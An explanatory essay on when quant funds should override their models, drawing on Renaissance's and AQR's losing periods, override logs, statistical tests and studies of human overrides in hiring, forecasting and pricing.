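Managers have months rather than hours to decide what to do about a slow loss, but they may not know its cause. In June and July 2025, some of the most sophisticated quant equity funds lost money steadily. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), published three months after the losing streak ended, tentatively linked the losses to funds closing crowded positions.

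A firm with months to respond can look for a fault and repair the model properly, but its clients may leave in the meantime. It takes about six years of returns to tell whether a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has stopped working, so the firm has to decide whether to keep or change the model long before then.

### Model changes that act as overrides

A firm that never overrides its model's trades can still change the model after losses. Suppose a fund has lost money for two years and its researchers test 20 altered versions. None is better than the original, but each version's yearly return differs from the original's by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For the average over two years, the standard deviation is 2.1 points (3 ÷ √2). If the differences are independent, the best of the 20 will typically look about 4 points a year better than the original. The researchers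 can present that version as an improvement and support the claim with a backtest. In practice they have removed the positions that lost the most, much as a frightened manager would have done by overriding the model.

Renaissance Technologies' published policy leaves room for changes of this kind. Its *Form ADV* (2020), a brochure that US managers file with the SEC, includes the exception that Peter Brown later described, for risks that the models underestimate. It also allows staff to update the system's data or "operational parameters" by hand, and to step in under "other exceptional or compelling circumstances". A parameter update could be routine maintenance or a hurried cut in risk.

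Evidence from outside the losing period helps to distinguish a real model change from a disguised override. If researchers found the problem before the losses began, or can show it using only other years, the case for change doesn't depend on the losses. In the example, the best version's 4-point advantage would disappear on data from outside the losing period.

It also helps to know whether the change went through the normal approval process. If a committee usually takes six months to decide on a proposal but approves this one in a week during a drawdown, the change is probably an override.

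Finally, the new rule should be one that would also have applied in good years. Researchers can test "halve any strategy that has lost money for two years" on the fund's whole history, including the times when following it would have meant selling just before a recovery, but they can't test a one-off decision to "halve this strategy now". None of this evidence is conclusive, because a bad year can expose a real fault that nobody had noticed.

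### Renaissance's institutional funds in 2020

In 2020, Medallion gained 76% while Renaissance's three funds for outside clients had their worst year. RIEF lost 19%, RIDA 32% and RIDGE 31%, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*.

The trouble began with the firm's beta models. Beta measures how far a fund moves with the market, and RIEF aimed for 0.4 or less, so a 10% fall in the S&P 500 should have led to a loss of no more than 4%. Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem* reported that RIEF lost far more than that in the first quarter. The monthly returns in ABCQuant's *Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) LLC Series B* can be used to continue the comparison.

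| Period | S&P 500 | Return implied by a beta of 0.4 | RIEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2020 | −20% | −8% | −14% |
| April to June 2020 | +21% | +8% | −1% |
| July to December 2020 | +22% | +9% | −5% |
| January 2021 | −1% | 0% | −9% |

Renaissance told clients in September 2020 that its funds had too little hedging in March and too much from April to June, because the models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble. The models cut market exposure after the fall and then missed much of the recovery, as people also do when they panic.

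That explanation covers only the first half of 2020. From July to the end of January 2021, RIEF lost another 14%, as much as in the first quarter, while the market rose. The firm never explained this slower loss nearly as clearly.

Renaissance also argued in its September letter that funds whose models learn from historical data were bound to perform abnormally in such an abnormal year, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020). But Medallion's models learn from historical data too. A more likely reason that its results differed from RIEF's is that Medallion trades much faster, so it soon has data from the new conditions.

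One Medallion investor told the trade magazine Institutional Investor, "There is nothing wrong with the models. It's just the world is wrong." This would not comfort a client of RIEF, because the fund has to trade in the markets as they are.

In mid-January 2021 the firm sent clients a statistical defence of its 2020 performance, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in aqtrader's forum thread *one of the industry’s best performing hedge fund firms, is down 13.4%* (2021). The firm put the chance of such a bad year at 1% or lower for each fund, but said the chance of at least one such year in the funds' long records was reasonably high. It compared 2020 to a run of five heads somewhere in 10,000 coin flips.

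The comparison makes 2020 look much more ordinary than it was. In 10,000 flips, a run of at least five heads is practically certain, and there will be about 156 such runs on average. If a year like 2020 has a 1% chance of occurring, RIEF had only a 14% chance of at least one in its first 15 full years. Counting all three funds raises that figure, but by less than if their losses were independent, because they tend to lose together.

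RIEF's record gave the firm some support. The fund had fallen 35% between 2007 and 2009, more than the 27% it lost between January 2020 and January 2021, and it recovered in about two years. But like James Ax's defence of Medallion in 1989, the letter's argument depends on the models still working, and Renaissance had already admitted that its beta models "have not performed as expected". Andrew Sterge, who ran another trading firm, told the Journal that the funds seemed to have heavy exposure to certain risks that kept losing them money. He noted that the letter didn't explain whether this exposure was deliberate.

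### Client withdrawals

RIEF's clients weren't leaving in April 2020, but in December they withdrew a net $1.85 billion across the three funds and asked for another $1.9 billion in January. People who heard a call with clients told Bloomberg, for *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses*, that executives attributed the losses to the odds and didn't adequately explain how they would fix the models.

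By June 2021, clients had withdrawn or asked to withdraw $11.2 billion, more than a quarter of the money in the three funds, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus With Meager Quant Returns*. Requests peaked in April. RIEF had reached its low in January, and it gained 33% over the rest of the year, so many clients left early in the recovery. The three funds gained 20%, 15% and 10% in 2021, according to Business Insider, but withdrawals still reached $14.6 billion by January 2022.

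Clients can have good reasons to leave a fund that may recover, because they can't inspect the model and they answer to other people for the losses. Celarier (2021) reported in *Providence’s Troubled Pension System Bet Big on Renaissance Technologies* that the underfunded pension system of Providence, Rhode Island, had 9% of its assets in a Renaissance fund that fell almost 20%, which cost the system nearly 2% of its total assets. Some clients couldn't leave when they wanted to. In May 2021, Credit Suisse held back some withdrawals from a fund that gave its customers access to Renaissance, according to SWFI's *Renaissance Technologies Holds Back Some Client Withdrawals* (2021).

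When investors withdraw money, a fund's positions shrink without an override because the sizing formula scales positions to the fund's capital. The fund pays trading costs on these sales, and Renaissance warns in its brochure that heavy withdrawals can leave the remaining portfolio harder and more expensive to sell.

They also give the manager a financial reason to change the model. RIEF's management fee was up to 1.5% of assets, so it fell as clients left. Its performance fee, where it charged one, was up to 10% of profits and applied only after a client had recovered earlier losses. Money invested at the peak had to gain 37% from the January 2021 low to reach that point. A firm that depends on such fees might change the model just to have something to tell clients.

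Renaissance could keep its model through a long losing period because client withdrawals posed little threat to its business. By mid-2021 it was mostly managing its own insiders' money, and Nick Patterson, a former executive, said in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Investor Exodus Nears $15 Billion Despite 2021 Gains* (2022) that the company wasn't "remotely in any danger" while Medallion was doing well. Few other managers could have $14.6 billion of client money withdrawn with so little at stake. For several years after withdrawals began in late 2007, even Renaissance considered closing its outside funds, but it decided to keep them and lower the fees.

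### What Renaissance changed

Renaissance told clients in April 2020 that it was "vigorously exploring" ways to improve the beta models and the systems that control how the funds use them. By September it had moved more staff to the outside funds and said that fixing those funds was the company's highest priority. The firm hasn't published what those staff found or whether they changed the models. By January 2022, it had stopped commenting on performance in its letters to clients.

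RIEF had aimed to hold $100 more in shares than it sold short for every $100 of capital. ABCQuant's description of the fund says that from February 2023 or later, Renaissance intended to treat that $100 as a maximum instead of a target. RIEF had regained its old peak in December 2022, so the firm wasn't making this change at the bottom of a drawdown, and the new limit applies in good years and bad. It therefore looks like a change to the model or the fund's mandate rather than a disguised override, although nothing public connects it to the losses of 2020.

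Holding on did not clearly benefit clients. In the five years to February 2024, RIEF gained 26%, while the S&P 500 rose by about 85%. RIEF was supposed to take less risk than the index, so it would be expected to trail in a rising market, but the gap was large and clients had paid for skill.

### From October 2025 to October 2026

RIEF gained 22.7% in 2024, its best year since 2011. It fell 5.1% in July 2025, its second losing month in a row, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month amid quant headwinds* (2025). In October, RIEF lost 14.4% and RIDA lost 15.6%, Institutional Investor reported.

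Most of RIEF's October loss came by the 10th, when the fund was down about 15%, according to Hedgeweek, in a month when quant long-short funds as a group were down only 1.7%. Taub (2025), in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, reported that RIEF gained 12.65% in November, which still left it below its September level.

Both funds lost roughly 4% from the start of 2026 to 9 January, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Renaissance, Schonfeld, and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants* (2026). In October, during that autumn's market turmoil, many quant funds lost about 1%, but RIEF gained 6% and RIDA 4.6%. That brought their gains for the year to 12.3% and 22.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

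Clients who left Renaissance's funds after October 2025 missed a strong year. Renaissance declined to comment on the losses and has published nothing about later changes, so it is unclear whether it kept its models as they were. The old models may have recovered, new ones may have replaced them, or the funds may have been lucky.

### AQR and the small tilt towards value

AQR has been much more open about a long losing period and how it responded. Its losses came from value investing, which means buying shares that are cheap relative to measures such as earnings or book value and, in some funds, shorting expensive ones. Value is one of several factors, or characteristics of shares, that AQR's models combine. By late 2019 value had done badly for most of a decade, and AQR had to decide whether to hold less of it, the same amount or more.

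AQR set out its policy in *Sin a Little* (2015), which called market timing an investing sin but advised investors to "sin a little." For years afterwards, Cliff Asness argued against increasing the weight on value because he thought timing was hard and value didn't look unusually cheap despite its losses.

Asness changed his mind in November 2019. In AQR's *It's Time for a Venial Value-Timing Sin*, he explained that for almost two years, value's losses had come more from prices and less from the companies' results. A share becomes cheaper relative to earnings if its price falls and its earnings don't, but not if both fall by 20%. AQR therefore moved to a small overweight in value.

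The firm limited the tilt to a size it would be content to hold forever, as Asness later explained in AQR's *A Gut Punch*. In a portfolio of four equally weighted factors, for example, managers might raise value from 25% to 31% by taking 2 percentage points from each of the others. If value then lost 10% and the rest were flat, the tilt would cost the portfolio an extra 0.6%. Moving everything into value would have cost an extra 7.5%.

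The losses came almost at once. Between 1 January and 13 February 2020, large US value shares trailed growth shares (expensive shares in companies that investors expect to grow quickly) by 6.4 percentage points, the worst stretch of that length since at least 2010. In AQR's *Never Has a Venial Sin Been Punished This Quickly and Violently!* (2020), Asness wrote that the firm planned to do "very little" in response. He argued that nothing had changed except that value had become cheaper. He also thought value paid off in the long run partly because it was so hard to stick with.

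Asness was especially scathing about firms that change their process because they are in pain. He called this the only strategy he had ever seen with a Sharpe ratio of −5, though he admitted that this was anecdote, not data. He wrote that such firms never give pain as the reason because they can always find research to justify the change afterwards. Years later, after a strong 2025, he said in OSV's *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble* that a good year feels about a third as good as an equally bad year feels bad. If other managers feel the same way, they will change their models more often after losses than after gains, whatever the evidence.

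He kept testing the case against value. In AQR's *Is Systematic Value Investing Dead*, published in May 2020, he took the popular explanations for why value no longer worked, removed the shares that best fitted each one, and measured how cheap value looked without them. This check was useful because a few giant technology companies might have accounted for the whole valuation gap.

The tilt has some features of a proper model change. AQR had published the principle before most of the losses, and it had refused to tilt during years when value was losing but not exceptionally cheap, so losses alone didn't trigger the change. The firm could also apply the same principle to hold less value when it is unusually expensive. But people decided how cheap value had to be and how far to tilt, and AQR's account doesn't describe any formal approval. An investor could reasonably call the tilt a small override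 made through the model's weights.

AQR's Equity Market Neutral Fund was down 19% for 2020 by mid-November. A different fund, Absolute Return, began recovering at the end of 2020, gained 16.8% in 2021 and more than 18% in 2022, and was up another 10.8% by August 2023, according to Institutional Investor. Equity Market Neutral returned about 15% in the first five months of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Hails Return of ‘Basic Rational Investing’* (2025).

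These gains support the decision to keep value in the models. They are much weaker evidence about the tilt, which was only a small part of portfolios that also held other factors. AQR's assets under management also fell, from about $185 billion in early 2020, according to MoneyWeek's *Cliff Asness*, to $116 billion in December 2024, after four years in which its strategies had largely recovered.

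### Asness and the machines

Asness used to make the final call on how much weight to give each factor, as he did in 2019, but AQR now leaves part of that decision to AI. "It turns out it's annoyingly better than me," he said in Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His* (2024). By April 2025, machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

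Asness admitted that the change made him uncomfortable. He said a firm can sometimes do without economic reasoning where data are plentiful, but still needs some where they are scarce. Data on value's extremes are scarce because AQR has lived through only two, the technology bubble that ended in 2000 and the one that followed 2018. A model can learn from millions of daily share prices how to weight factors in ordinary conditions, but it can't learn much from two episodes about when to give more weight to a strategy that has been failing for years.

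A machine that sets the weights also won't feel the pain Asness described. But if its designers train it on recent returns, it could respond to losses in a similar way, by cutting the weights of whatever had recently done badly. Renaissance's beta models made a comparable mistake in 2020 without any human panic.

### The funds that didn't survive

Michael Trotsky, the investment chief of Massachusetts's state pension fund and a long-standing AQR client, told Institutional Investor that Asness "absolutely is a survivor". He meant it as praise, but survivors' accounts can make keeping a model look safer than it is. Suppose 100 firms keep their models through a long loss, and the 60 with sound models all recover while the 40 with broken ones all close. Ten years later, every manager still around to be interviewed will say that keeping the model worked.

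Surviving a long losing period takes money as well as a good model. Renaissance had Medallion, and AQR managed $185 billion before its assets shrank. A small firm with an equally good model might have lost its clients before the recovery.

Funds that failed are harder to study. Goldman Sachs's Global Alpha, a quant fund that lost heavily in August 2007, shrank from about $12 billion at its peak to less than $2 billion when the bank closed it in 2011. But its managers could have changed the model many times in those four years, so it isn't a clear example of a fund that kept its model and failed.

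RIDGE comes closer. It lost 31% in 2020 and gained 10% in 2021, so a client who invested $100 at the start of 2020 had about $76 at the end of 2021. Its assets fell by 49% between December 2019 and November 2021. On 31 December 2023, Renaissance merged it into RIDA, so RIDGE no longer has a separate performance record. The merger wasn't a liquidation, though, and the firm may have had other reasons to combine two similar funds.

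One hedge fund database appears to omit RIDA's worst year. Institutional Investor, citing the database, called 2024 the fund's best year "since the fund's inception in 2021", but RIDA was trading well before then and lost 32% in 2020. The database may simply be tracking a newer share class, but anyone who used it to study how Renaissance's funds cope with long losses would miss the largest one.

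## Measuring whether overrides help

Needless overrides are easy to forget, so a firm needs records to judge its overrides fairly. In a passage quoted by Greenbackd, Ian Ayres asked people to at least "keep track of how experts fare when they wave off" a formula's suggestions. A fund can do this with an override log that records each override, the reason for it, and what the model would have earned without it. Renaissance, Man AHL and D. E. Shaw have not published such a log.

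### Keeping an override log

Suppose the hypothetical fund's model calls for 20 gold contracts, worth $500,000 each, and the chief risk officer halves the position on a Monday. The entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | Decision at 2:10 pm on Monday; last order filled at the close |
| People | Chief risk officer decided; head of research disagreed |
| Reason | A central bank may announce large gold sales this week, and the model has no input for that |
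| Aim | Limit the loss if gold falls sharply |
| Expected end | Friday's close, unless someone renews the cut |
| Model | Saved copy of the rules, with a target of 20 contracts |

Staff have to write all this before they know the outcome, just as researchers should write down a hypothesis before the backtest. They should also record the time of the decision separately from the time of the trades. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI trading agent whose screen once showed the time of an order as the time of the trade, a 17-hour error that misled its operator.

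The saved copy of the rules then keeps running in simulation, with its own simulated holdings and capital. If staff used the fund's real capital instead, the override would affect the baseline too. Suppose trading costs $500 a contract, and gold falls $10,000 a contract by Wednesday, when the model lowers its target to 16, and recovers $5,000 by Friday, when the cut ends.

| | Untouched model | Fund |
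|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday | 20 contracts lose $200,000 | 10 contracts lose $100,000 |
| Wednesday to Friday | 16 contracts gain $80,000 | 10 contracts gain $50,000 |
| Trading costs | $2,000 for selling 4 | $8,000 for selling 10 and buying back 6 |
| Result | −$122,000 | −$58,000 |

The override saved $64,000. The fund held ten fewer contracts than the model called for over two days and six fewer over another two. With gold's volatility at 16%, a difference of that size typically gains or loses about $82,000, so an arbitrary cut of the same size would have saved at least this much about one time in five. Dividing the saving by that typical gain or loss gives a score of about 0.8, which staff can compare with the scores of overrides in calmer or more volatile markets.

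The simulation can overstate how well the model would have done. If the fund's lenders would have forced it to sell during the override, as they might have in August 2007, the simulation has to include those sales. A large fund also has to estimate how far its own trades moved the price.

### Fifty years of overrides

The simplest test of a log is to count how often the overrides beat the model. If they have no value, they should succeed about 50% of the time. Suppose they really succeed 60% of the time, and the firm wants a test with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the skill. The number of overrides it needs is

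n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

If 60% of a firm's overrides succeed, it needs about 153 of them to show that they help. At three overrides a year, that takes 51 years, which is longer than Renaissance has existed. If the true success rate is 55%, the firm needs about 617 overrides, which would take about two centuries. Even at 70%, it needs 37 overrides, which would take 12 years.

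Using the scores instead of counting successes somewhat reduces the number of overrides needed, because a big success then counts for more than a small one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the number needed falls from 153 to about 97, which would take 32 years to collect.

Scores also account for the size of gains and losses, which success rates ignore. The analyst who feared a 15% fall in a carmaker's shares needed only a 13% chance of being right to justify selling, so overrides like that one make money even if four out of five fail. A manager who is right 60% of the time can still lose the fund money if the gains are small and the losses are large.

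All these figures assume that the overrides are independent. If the risk officer halves 40 positions in one afternoon for the same reason, that is one override, and a firm that counts it as 40 will greatly overestimate how much evidence it has.

### Learning from near misses, smaller adjustments and pooled records

A firm can learn faster by also logging the overrides that people proposed but didn't make. Suppose it carries out three overrides a year and rejects nine. If staff simulate the rejected ones, the firm gets 12 results a year and reaches 153 in about 13 years. The combined results measure whether people's proposals help, which is slightly different from whether the firm's overrides help. If the approved proposals score much better than the rejected ones, whoever approves them is adding value.

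Staff could also make many small adjustments instead of a few large ones. A firm might let them raise or lower any position by up to 5% if they first write down a reason. With 100 independent adjustments a year, the test takes about 18 months, and each mistake costs little. The result may not apply to crises, though, because someone who is good at adjusting a wheat position on a quiet day isn't necessarily good at deciding whether to halve the fund's positions during a market panic.

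Pooling records across firms would help measure overrides made in crises. If 17 firms each logged three overrides a year, they would have 153 in three years. They would have to agree on what counts as an override and submit their failures along with their successes. The bigger obstacle is that firms tend to override at the same time, for the same reason. If all 17 cut their positions in the same bad week, the pool gains little more than one independent result.

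### Evidence from investing

In the largest study of its kind, Harvey and colleagues compared human and computer-run investing across more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. They removed the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources, such as a general rise in shares or bonds, and divided what remained by its volatility.

| | Systematic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Funds trading on broad economic moves: remaining yearly return | 4.85% | 1.57% |
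| The same funds: return divided by volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Share funds: remaining yearly return | 1.11% | 1.22% |
| Share funds: return divided by volatility | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Neither gap in returns was statistically significant at the 5% level. Despite their ties to Man Group, the four authors warned readers not to conclude that such funds are inherently better.

A test of overrides has to compare the same model's returns with and without them. Comparing systematic funds with discretionary ones doesn't do this, because a systematic fund that often overrules its model still counts as systematic, and discretionary managers may never have had a model to overrule. If a model earns 5% a year and overrides reduce that by one percentage point, the database shows only a systematic fund that earned 4%.

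A comparison by the investor Joel Greenblatt comes closer to measuring whether overrides help. His firm offered clients two kinds of account, both limited to the same list of shares, ranked by a formula. In automatic accounts, the firm bought and sold the top-ranked shares on a schedule. In self-managed accounts, clients chose which listed shares to trade and when. *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012) reports that over two years the automatic accounts returned 84.1%, the self-managed ones 59.4% and the S&P 500 62.7%. The best-performing self-managed account belonged to a client who bought shares at the start and never traded again.

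Greenblatt thought clients had skipped many of the biggest winners because they had read bad news about those companies. The news often turned out to be a false broken leg, a fact that seems to justify an override but doesn't. Many clients also sold shares after losses without replacing them, or bought more after gains.

The gap of almost 25 percentage points doesn't show how much harm each habit did. An account that put 70% of its money into the automatic portfolio at the start and kept the rest in cash would have returned about 59%, with less risk and no bad choices of shares. The clients chose their own type of account, and more than 90% chose the automatic one, so those who managed their own money may have been unusual. Greenblatt's firm was also selling the accounts that did best.

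### An AI trading agent with a human supervisor

Zhang provides a rare record of a person supervising an automated trading agent. Since August 2026, the agent has traded a practice account at live market prices. Each night it reviews its trading and proposes changes to its rules. For two and a half weeks, its operator had to approve every change, accepting four and rejecting two. Both rejected proposals had passed every automatic check, so the rejections came from disagreements about the market. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically, and the agent made 56. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days.

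Most of these interventions concerned model changes rather than single trades. Zhang counts them but doesn't report whether they made money. Because the system saves every version of its rules, someone could find out by simulating the rejected and deleted ones. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) examines whether trading agents obey the risk rules people set for them, not whether human overrides help.

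No public study appears to have compared a real fund's returns with overrides to what its model would have earned without them. The best evidence comes from businesses that make thousands of similar decisions and record them.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants took a test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test made workers stay about 25% longer on average, which mattered to the firms because half their workers left within 99 days. The study then measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test by hiring someone over an applicant with a better rating. On average, managers did so in 22% of the cases where they could have.

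Managers who overruled the hiring test more often made worse hires. Those whose rate of overruling was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

The economists also studied applicants whom managers had passed over but who got a job at the same firm a month or more later. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows 12% longer, than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. The difference between greens and yellows was about 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

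Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent overrides may be cases where a better-rated applicant had turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such refusals were less likely to explain an apparent override. An investment firm with many portfolio managers running similar models could likewise compare those who override often with those who rarely do, but few systematic funds have enough such managers.

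### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies use software to forecast demand for their products, and staff then adjust the forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, staff adjusted 75% of them. At the three companies that weren't retailers, adjustments lowered the average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it.

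Downward adjustments worked much better than upward ones, more than a third of which were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if staff had only been able to lower forecasts. They blamed the errors in upward adjustments on over-optimism, for example about the effect of a sales promotion.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, a deliberately high number, and calling it a forecast. A risk cut can be misjudged in the same way. If it was meant to keep the fund alive in a crash that never came, it will look like a failure in a log that records only the lost profit. A fairer measure is how much profit the fund gave up for each dollar of reduction in its worst likely loss.

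In a survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Investors might therefore be cautious when a fund says it documents its overrides.

Later evidence is less favourable to human judgement. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. It found little sign that staff made good use of information the software lacked. But correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, and a fund with a long enough log of overrides could try a similar correction. If the log showed that one risk officer's cuts were regularly twice as deep as they should have been, the firm could halve the next one.

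### Experiments that block overrides

In the strongest studies, researchers choose at random which overrides take effect. At Zalando, a large online fashion retailer in Europe, an algorithm sets prices and specialist managers can override them with lower ones. Three Zalando employees and an academic ran two such randomized experiments there, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024).

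In the first experiment, the researchers secretly blocked some of the managers' price cuts at random for 15 days. They chose from the half that looked worst in advance, based on the difference between the profit margins the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking the cuts raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit figure is hard to interpret because some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

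The second experiment covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Blocking every override had no clear effect on profit. Huelden and colleagues also split the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, so those overrides had helped. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

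The average effect of overrides can be near zero even when some help and others hurt, and a firm could tell them apart in advance. A fund might use its model to estimate how much profit each override will cost, log the estimate, and later check whether the overrides with the highest estimated costs did worse.

A fund could also randomize cuts that aren't urgent. Staff might pair similar positions they want to reduce, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to cut. They would have to keep each hedge together with the position it protects. A fund shouldn't randomize when its survival is in doubt, so this method can't test the overrides that matter most.

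In two other studies, of retail and pricing, people did better than a model where it probably had less relevant data. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that managers' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profit overall. The overrides increased profit for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model usually set more profitable prices than salespeople did, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

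### How far these results apply to trading

Fund staff have a harder task than shop staff because other investors move market prices before the fund can trade on what its staff notice. A shop's customers don't change its prices in advance, so a shop manager who notices a new fashion before the algorithm does can profit from it.

The success of downward sales adjustments also isn't evidence that funds should favour cuts. Downward adjustments did well partly because staff were too optimistic when they adjusted upwards, but people who cut a fund's positions in a crisis are more likely to be too frightened than too optimistic. The finding on large adjustments may not apply to funds either. Fildes and Goodwin thought that large adjustments worked because staff needed nerve to make them and so did it only with good reason. After three days of losses, a fund manager may need less nerve to make a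 large cut than to keep the positions.

The finding most likely to apply to systematic funds is that people overrule models too readily. It appears in hiring, forecasting and retail, among people who had good reason to decide well. These funds say they override models far less often than those businesses do, and they may already avoid many of the worst overrides.

### Why people abandon models

The right to override may also have a benefit that logs don't record. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that most people were happy to rely on a model until they saw it make mistakes. They then tended to switch to human forecasts, even after watching the model beat a person, a pattern the psychologists called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) instead reported that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human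 judgement. The two findings may be compatible, since Dietvorst's participants also liked the model before they saw it make mistakes.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then tested whether people would use a model more if they could adjust its predictions. They paid 288 people to predict students' test results, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept all the model's predictions or none. Others could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and a third group could change only half of the predictions. Participants who could make changes were much more likely to use the model, which made their predictions more accurate. In another experiment, the amount of control people had made surprisingly little difference.

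Systematic funds often make visible mistakes, which can cause staff and clients to lose faith. Suppose overrides cost a fund 0.3% a year, but having the option to override halves the yearly chance that the firm abandons a sound model, from 10% to 5%. If abandoning the model would cost the firm a 10% return, the option saves an average of 0.5% a year, more than the 0.3% that overrides cost. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that tightly limited overrides could provide most of this benefit, though they don't show that professional investors would be less likely to abandon a model they could override.

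### Renaissance's Nvidia shares

Outsiders usually have to judge funds by their public filings, which don't include the model's orders. Large US investment managers list most of their US shareholdings with the SEC at the end of each quarter. Renaissance cut its stake in the chipmaker Nvidia from about 7.1 million shares at the end of June 2026 to 23,170 at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies cuts Nvidia stake ahead of $500m share price rout*. It sold these shares before the price plunged that autumn.

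The filing doesn't show whether a model or a person decided to sell. Renaissance's forecasts may have changed, its models may have reacted to higher volatility, or its executives may have decided that the models underestimated a risk. Renaissance says its policy is not to interfere with its models, so a model most likely made the decision, but the sale itself is no further evidence of that. The filing also combines all the firm's funds and leaves out short sales, so outsiders can't tell how much Renaissance as a whole stood to gain or lose from Nvidia.

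It is also unclear whether selling made money. Hedgeweek reported that the original holding would have lost about $512 million between the end of September and 16 November. The article's figures imply a share price of about $200 at the end of June, $301 at the end of September and $229 on 16 November. If Renaissance sold at the end of September, it avoided that loss. If it sold at the start of July, it would have made about $200 million more by keeping the shares until 16 November.
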